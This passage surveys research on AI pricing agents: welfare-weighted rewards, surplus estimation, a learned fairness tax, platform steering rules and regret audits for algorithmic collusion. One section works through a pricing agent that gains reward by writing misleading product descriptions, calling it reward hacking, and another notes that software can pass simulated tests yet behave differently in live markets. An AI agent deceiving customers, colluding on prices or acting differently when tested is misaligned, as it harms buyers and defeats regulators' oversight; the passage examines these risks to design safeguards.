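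This explains their advice to weight customers' costs at least as heavily as revenue. They warn that an agent with misconfigured weights could raise the utility's revenue at customers' expense. With the weights they chose, the worst 5 percent of bills averaged 18 to 24 percent lower than without credits, and the utility's revenue stayed positive. Leaving out discomfort probably does less harm here than in a system that sets the price, because a household that badly needs its air conditioning can decline the credit.

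Avila, Hardan and colleagues (2022), in *Energy Pricing in P2P Energy Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give separate weights to the energy provider, to ordinary consumers and to households that also sell solar power. Prices in their model affect where customers buy electricity but not how much they use. If we ignore the neighbourhood's shared battery and give both kinds of household the same weight, the best retail price is the highest allowed when that weight is below one third and the lowest allowed when it is above. As with the inert insurance customers, even a small price cut takes as much from the provider as it saves customers, because they don't buy more when the price falls.

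### Estimating surplus from purchases

The electricity simulations assume a formula for each customer's discomfort, but a real shop sees only who buys. If it has charged several prices in comparable weeks, it can calculate upper and lower limits on consumer surplus. Suppose 40 people bought at 60, 30 at 70, 20 at 80, 10 at 90 and nobody at 100. Surplus at a price of 60 must be between 600 and 1,000, and it is exactly 800 if demand is linear.

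Few sellers test prices at which nobody buys, so they have to assume the shape of the rest of the demand curve. In the shop, a 1 percent price rise from 60 cuts sales by 1.5 percent. The shop can't tell from sales near 60 whether demand continues in a straight line, which would make consumer surplus 800, or whether every further 1 percent rise also cuts sales by 1.5 percent, which would make it 4,800.

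An agent comparing two prices needs only the difference in consumer surplus between them. If cutting the price from 60 to 50 raises sales from 40 to 50 units, buyers gain between 400 and 500, regardless of demand at higher prices. A seller could therefore use a welfare weight with fairly ordinary sales data, provided that demand is stable and customers know what they are buying.

An agent that also writes the product descriptions can break the second condition. With w = 0.5 and honest descriptions, its reward is 2,133. If misleading claims make every customer overrate the product by 20, the agent charges 53 and its reward rises to 3,333, while customers' true surplus falls from 1,422 to 889. Deception adds 1,200 to this agent's reward, compared with 900 for an agent that maximises profit alone. The welfare term makes deception more attractive because it also counts benefits that customers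 only imagine. This is reward hacking in the strict sense, since the designer wanted real surplus.

Like the Taobao coupon agent, this agent will also tend to pick prices whose surplus it overestimates by chance. It could make customers seem more willing to pay than they are by trying high prices only during festivals. A sensible precaution is to estimate surplus separately, from prices chosen at random, and to keep the agent away from the descriptions.

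### A tax on unfair pricing

A seller whose objective gives no weight to consumer welfare will still respond to taxes. *Fairness Incentives in Response to Unfair Dynamic Pricing* (Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues, 2024) trains a reinforcement-learning agent to act as a government planner that taxes four simulated firms.

Each firm charges one price to two groups of customers, one of which is more sensitive to price and so buys less. The firm's fairness score, a version of demand fairness, is 1 minus the difference between the share of customers who buy in one group and the share who buy in the other. The planner sets a tax rate for each of five fairness brackets, pays out all the revenue as subsidies, and decides how to split the subsidies between the groups. The planner's reward is the firms' average after-tax profit multiplied by fairness.

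A flat 30 percent tax on profit wouldn't change prices, because the price that maximises profit also maximises the 70 percent the firm keeps. The brackets change a firm's behaviour by taxing profit at a lower rate when its prices are fairer. Suppose a firm earns 100 at its most profitable price and pays 30 percent tax, but could earn 85 at a fairer price and pay 10 percent. It keeps 70 at the first price and 76.50 at the second, so it switches to the fairer one.

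| | Fairness | Profit | Profit × fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0.41 | 2.77 | 1.21 |
| No tax, firms pursue fairness themselves | 0.76 | 2.40 | 1.87 |
| Tax fixed in advance | 0.72 | 2.25 | 1.64 |
| Tax based on firms' fairness and profits | 0.80 | 2.23 | 1.78 |
| Tax revised every period | 0.79 | 2.51 | 2.06 |

The planner learned to tax fairer firms less. The version that revises the tax every period also gave about two thirds of the subsidy to the under-served group, and Thibodeau and colleagues report that it beat the self-regulating firms by 13 percent. The real figure is closer to 10 percent, because they scored one self-regulating firm at 0.77 when its profit times its fairness is 0.97. The subsidies bring in customers the firms would otherwise lose, which helps explain how a planner could beat firms that were already trying to be fair.

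However, the planner's reward omits consumer surplus, and a firm can narrow the gap between groups by selling to fewer people. If the shop raises a single price from 60 to 80, the gap between students and other customers shrinks from 40 percentage points to 20, because no student buys at either price and fewer other customers buy at 80. One of the four simulated firms had a fair price above its profit-maximising price, and its score ended lower than with no tax.

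Such a planner would be very hard to use in practice. The simulated firms have no competitors and respond perfectly to each new tax. A real tax authority would need data on who buys from each firm, and Thibodeau and colleagues concede that it is unclear how the authority would assess each firm's fairness. The rates for each bracket also varied between training runs, which would make them difficult to justify to the companies being taxed.

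### Platforms that favour cheaper sellers

An online marketplace has more immediate power over its sellers because it decides which of them buyers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that reward price cuts with more exposure to buyers.

This reward can be strong in the market with two Q-learning sellers. When both charge 1.78, a seller that cuts its price to 1.75 raises its profit by about 3 percent. If the platform instead shows each buyer only the cheaper seller, and picks one at random when the prices match, the same cut nearly doubles the seller's profit, from 0.276 to 0.548.

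That may not be enough, because the rival can take the place back in the next round, and Q-learning sellers learn to punish price cuts. In the simulations by Asker and colleagues, prices ended far above cost even though customers bought only from the cheaper seller. Johnson and colleagues therefore also consider rules that depend on past behaviour. Under one such rule, a seller that cuts its price can keep an advantage in later rounds as long as it doesn't raise the price again, which weakens the rival's threat to retaliate. Their simulations suggest that lowering prices may require rules like these, which deliberately treat sellers unequally.

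Hiding sellers also hurts buyers by reducing variety. In the Q-learning market, buyers who see one seller are better off than buyers who see two sellers charging 1.78 each only if the one they see charges less than about 1.61.

The platform must also want lower prices. But if it takes a percentage of sales in this market, it earns about 6 percent more when both sellers charge 1.78 than when they charge the competitive price of 1.47. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* suggests that a platform facing competition might also care about sellers' profits and consumer surplus, because these encourage people to join. Its model puts a weight of ω on the platform's profit and 1 − ω on sellers' profits and consumer surplus. At ω = 0.5, the platform maximises total surplus, as it would with a welfare weight of 1. A platform without serious rivals has much less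 reason to choose such a weight.

### Auditing price records for regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test that doesn't depend on a platform. A regulator uses a seller's records to estimate how much more the seller could have earned with different prices, given what its rivals were charging at the time. That amount is the seller's *regret*. Regret is low for a competitive seller, whose price is already close to the most profitable reply to its rivals, and stays high for a colluding seller, which keeps passing up profitable price cuts.

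The two Q-learning sellers would fail the audit, because either one could have raised its profit by a tenth by cutting its price from 1.78 to 1.58 if its rival's price had stayed the same. The audit deliberately ignores retaliation, even though a seller could object that its rival would have responded to the cut. In a 1988 case that Hartline and colleagues quote, Judge Breyer wondered how a court could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". Requiring low regret is one way to do that, and it is reasonable because known algorithms can bring regret towards zero whatever their rivals do.

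The simplest version of regret compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. Hartline and colleagues use a stricter version, called *calibrated regret* or *swap regret*:

R = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [ u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t) ]

Here u_t(p) is the profit that price p would have earned in round t, and T is the number of rounds. The rule σ replaces each price the seller used with another, such as "whenever you charged 0.66, charge 0.60 instead".

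One example shows why the stricter version is necessary. Two sellers have unit costs of 0.10 and 0.20, and each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. The first seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, matching its rival's high price, and earns about 0.178 per buyer. No single price would earn more, so the seller passes the simple test, even though replacing 0.66 with 0.60 would raise its profit to about 0.191. The stricter test detects this missed profit.

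Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, found a second reason. If a seller's algorithm meets only the simple standard, a clever rival can manipulate that seller into charging high prices, even when neither has private information. Both sellers then earn more than they would under competition, and both still meet the simple standard.

The audit uses records from the live market. Calvano and colleagues propose testing a seller's software in a simulated market, but software can behave well in a test and differently afterwards. Hartline and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a warning of this.

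Sales records don't contain the profit from prices the seller didn't charge, so the auditor has to estimate it from random price changes, as an insurer could with randomised quotes. The first version of the audit required every possible price to have some chance of being charged in every round. The 2025 version drops this requirement and assumes the highest regret consistent with the data for prices the seller never tried.

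Accurate estimates may take a lot of data. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives a number of rounds that is always enough for the first version, in proportion to

(k P / (a R))² log(k / δ)

Here k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest price, a is the smallest probability of trying any price, R is the regret the regulator tolerates and δ is the chance of a wrong result. With ten prices, each tried at least 1 percent of the time, a tolerated regret of 5 percent of the highest price and a 5 percent chance of error, the bound is about 2 billion rounds, leaving out a constant. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real markets may need far fewer rounds. But a petrol station that changes its price every hour has fewer than 9,000 rounds a year.

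### What the audit can miss

A regulator often doesn't know a seller's costs, so the audit passes a seller if its regret would be low for at least one cost within a plausible range. The two colluding sellers in the Q-learning market have a unit cost of 1 and charge 1.78, which is what honest competitors would charge if their unit cost were about 1.35. The colluding sellers therefore pass if the regulator accepts costs up to 1.40. Hartline and colleagues simulated Q-learning sellers and found that the audit detected high regret when the permitted range of costs was narrow, but not when it extended far above the true cost.

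Hartline and colleagues propose combining two approaches from American antitrust law. Failing the audit would be illegal in itself, as price-fixing is. The regulator would decide which costs are plausible by looking at market conditions, as courts do when they judge whether a practice is reasonable. A seller could still pass by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less. Hartline and colleagues accept this because a regulator can't know what a seller is thinking.

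The audit also passes exploitation that involves no collusion. A monopoly shop that charges 60 has no regret, and neither does the insurer that charges its inert customers 600. If the insurer charged them 500, it would have regret, because it could have earned more.

### Who must cooperate, and what they must measure

| Approach | Who must act | What they must measure | Who may get no help |
|---|---|---|---|
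| Welfare weight | The seller | How surplus changes with price | Customers who won't leave |
| Tax and subsidy | A government | Each firm's profit and the share of each group that buys | Groups that are equally overcharged |
| Steering rules | A platform | Posted prices, now and in the past | People who don't shop around |
| Regret audit | A regulator, with sellers' records | Prices, sales, price probabilities and plausible costs | Customers of a monopoly |

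Apart from a ban, steering rules need the least information, because the platform already has the prices. San Francisco has banned automated rent-setting, and Hartline and colleagues object that the ban also excludes software that would make the market more competitive.

Every approach except the welfare weight can work even when the seller cares only about profit. The welfare weight depends on the seller's goodwill unless a law requires it. To enforce such a law, someone would have to inspect the reward and the surplus estimates behind it, which are easier to manipulate than a posted price.

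Some of these measures can also conflict. With a welfare weight of 0.5, the shop charges 46.70 and gives up 178 of profit, so an auditor would find substantial regret. A low unit cost couldn't plausibly explain the price either, because a profit-maximising shop would charge that little only if its unit cost were negative. A rule that every pricing agent must pass the audit would therefore prohibit this shop from favouring its customers with a lower price. The regulator could avoid that by counting only the profit a seller missed by not charging less.
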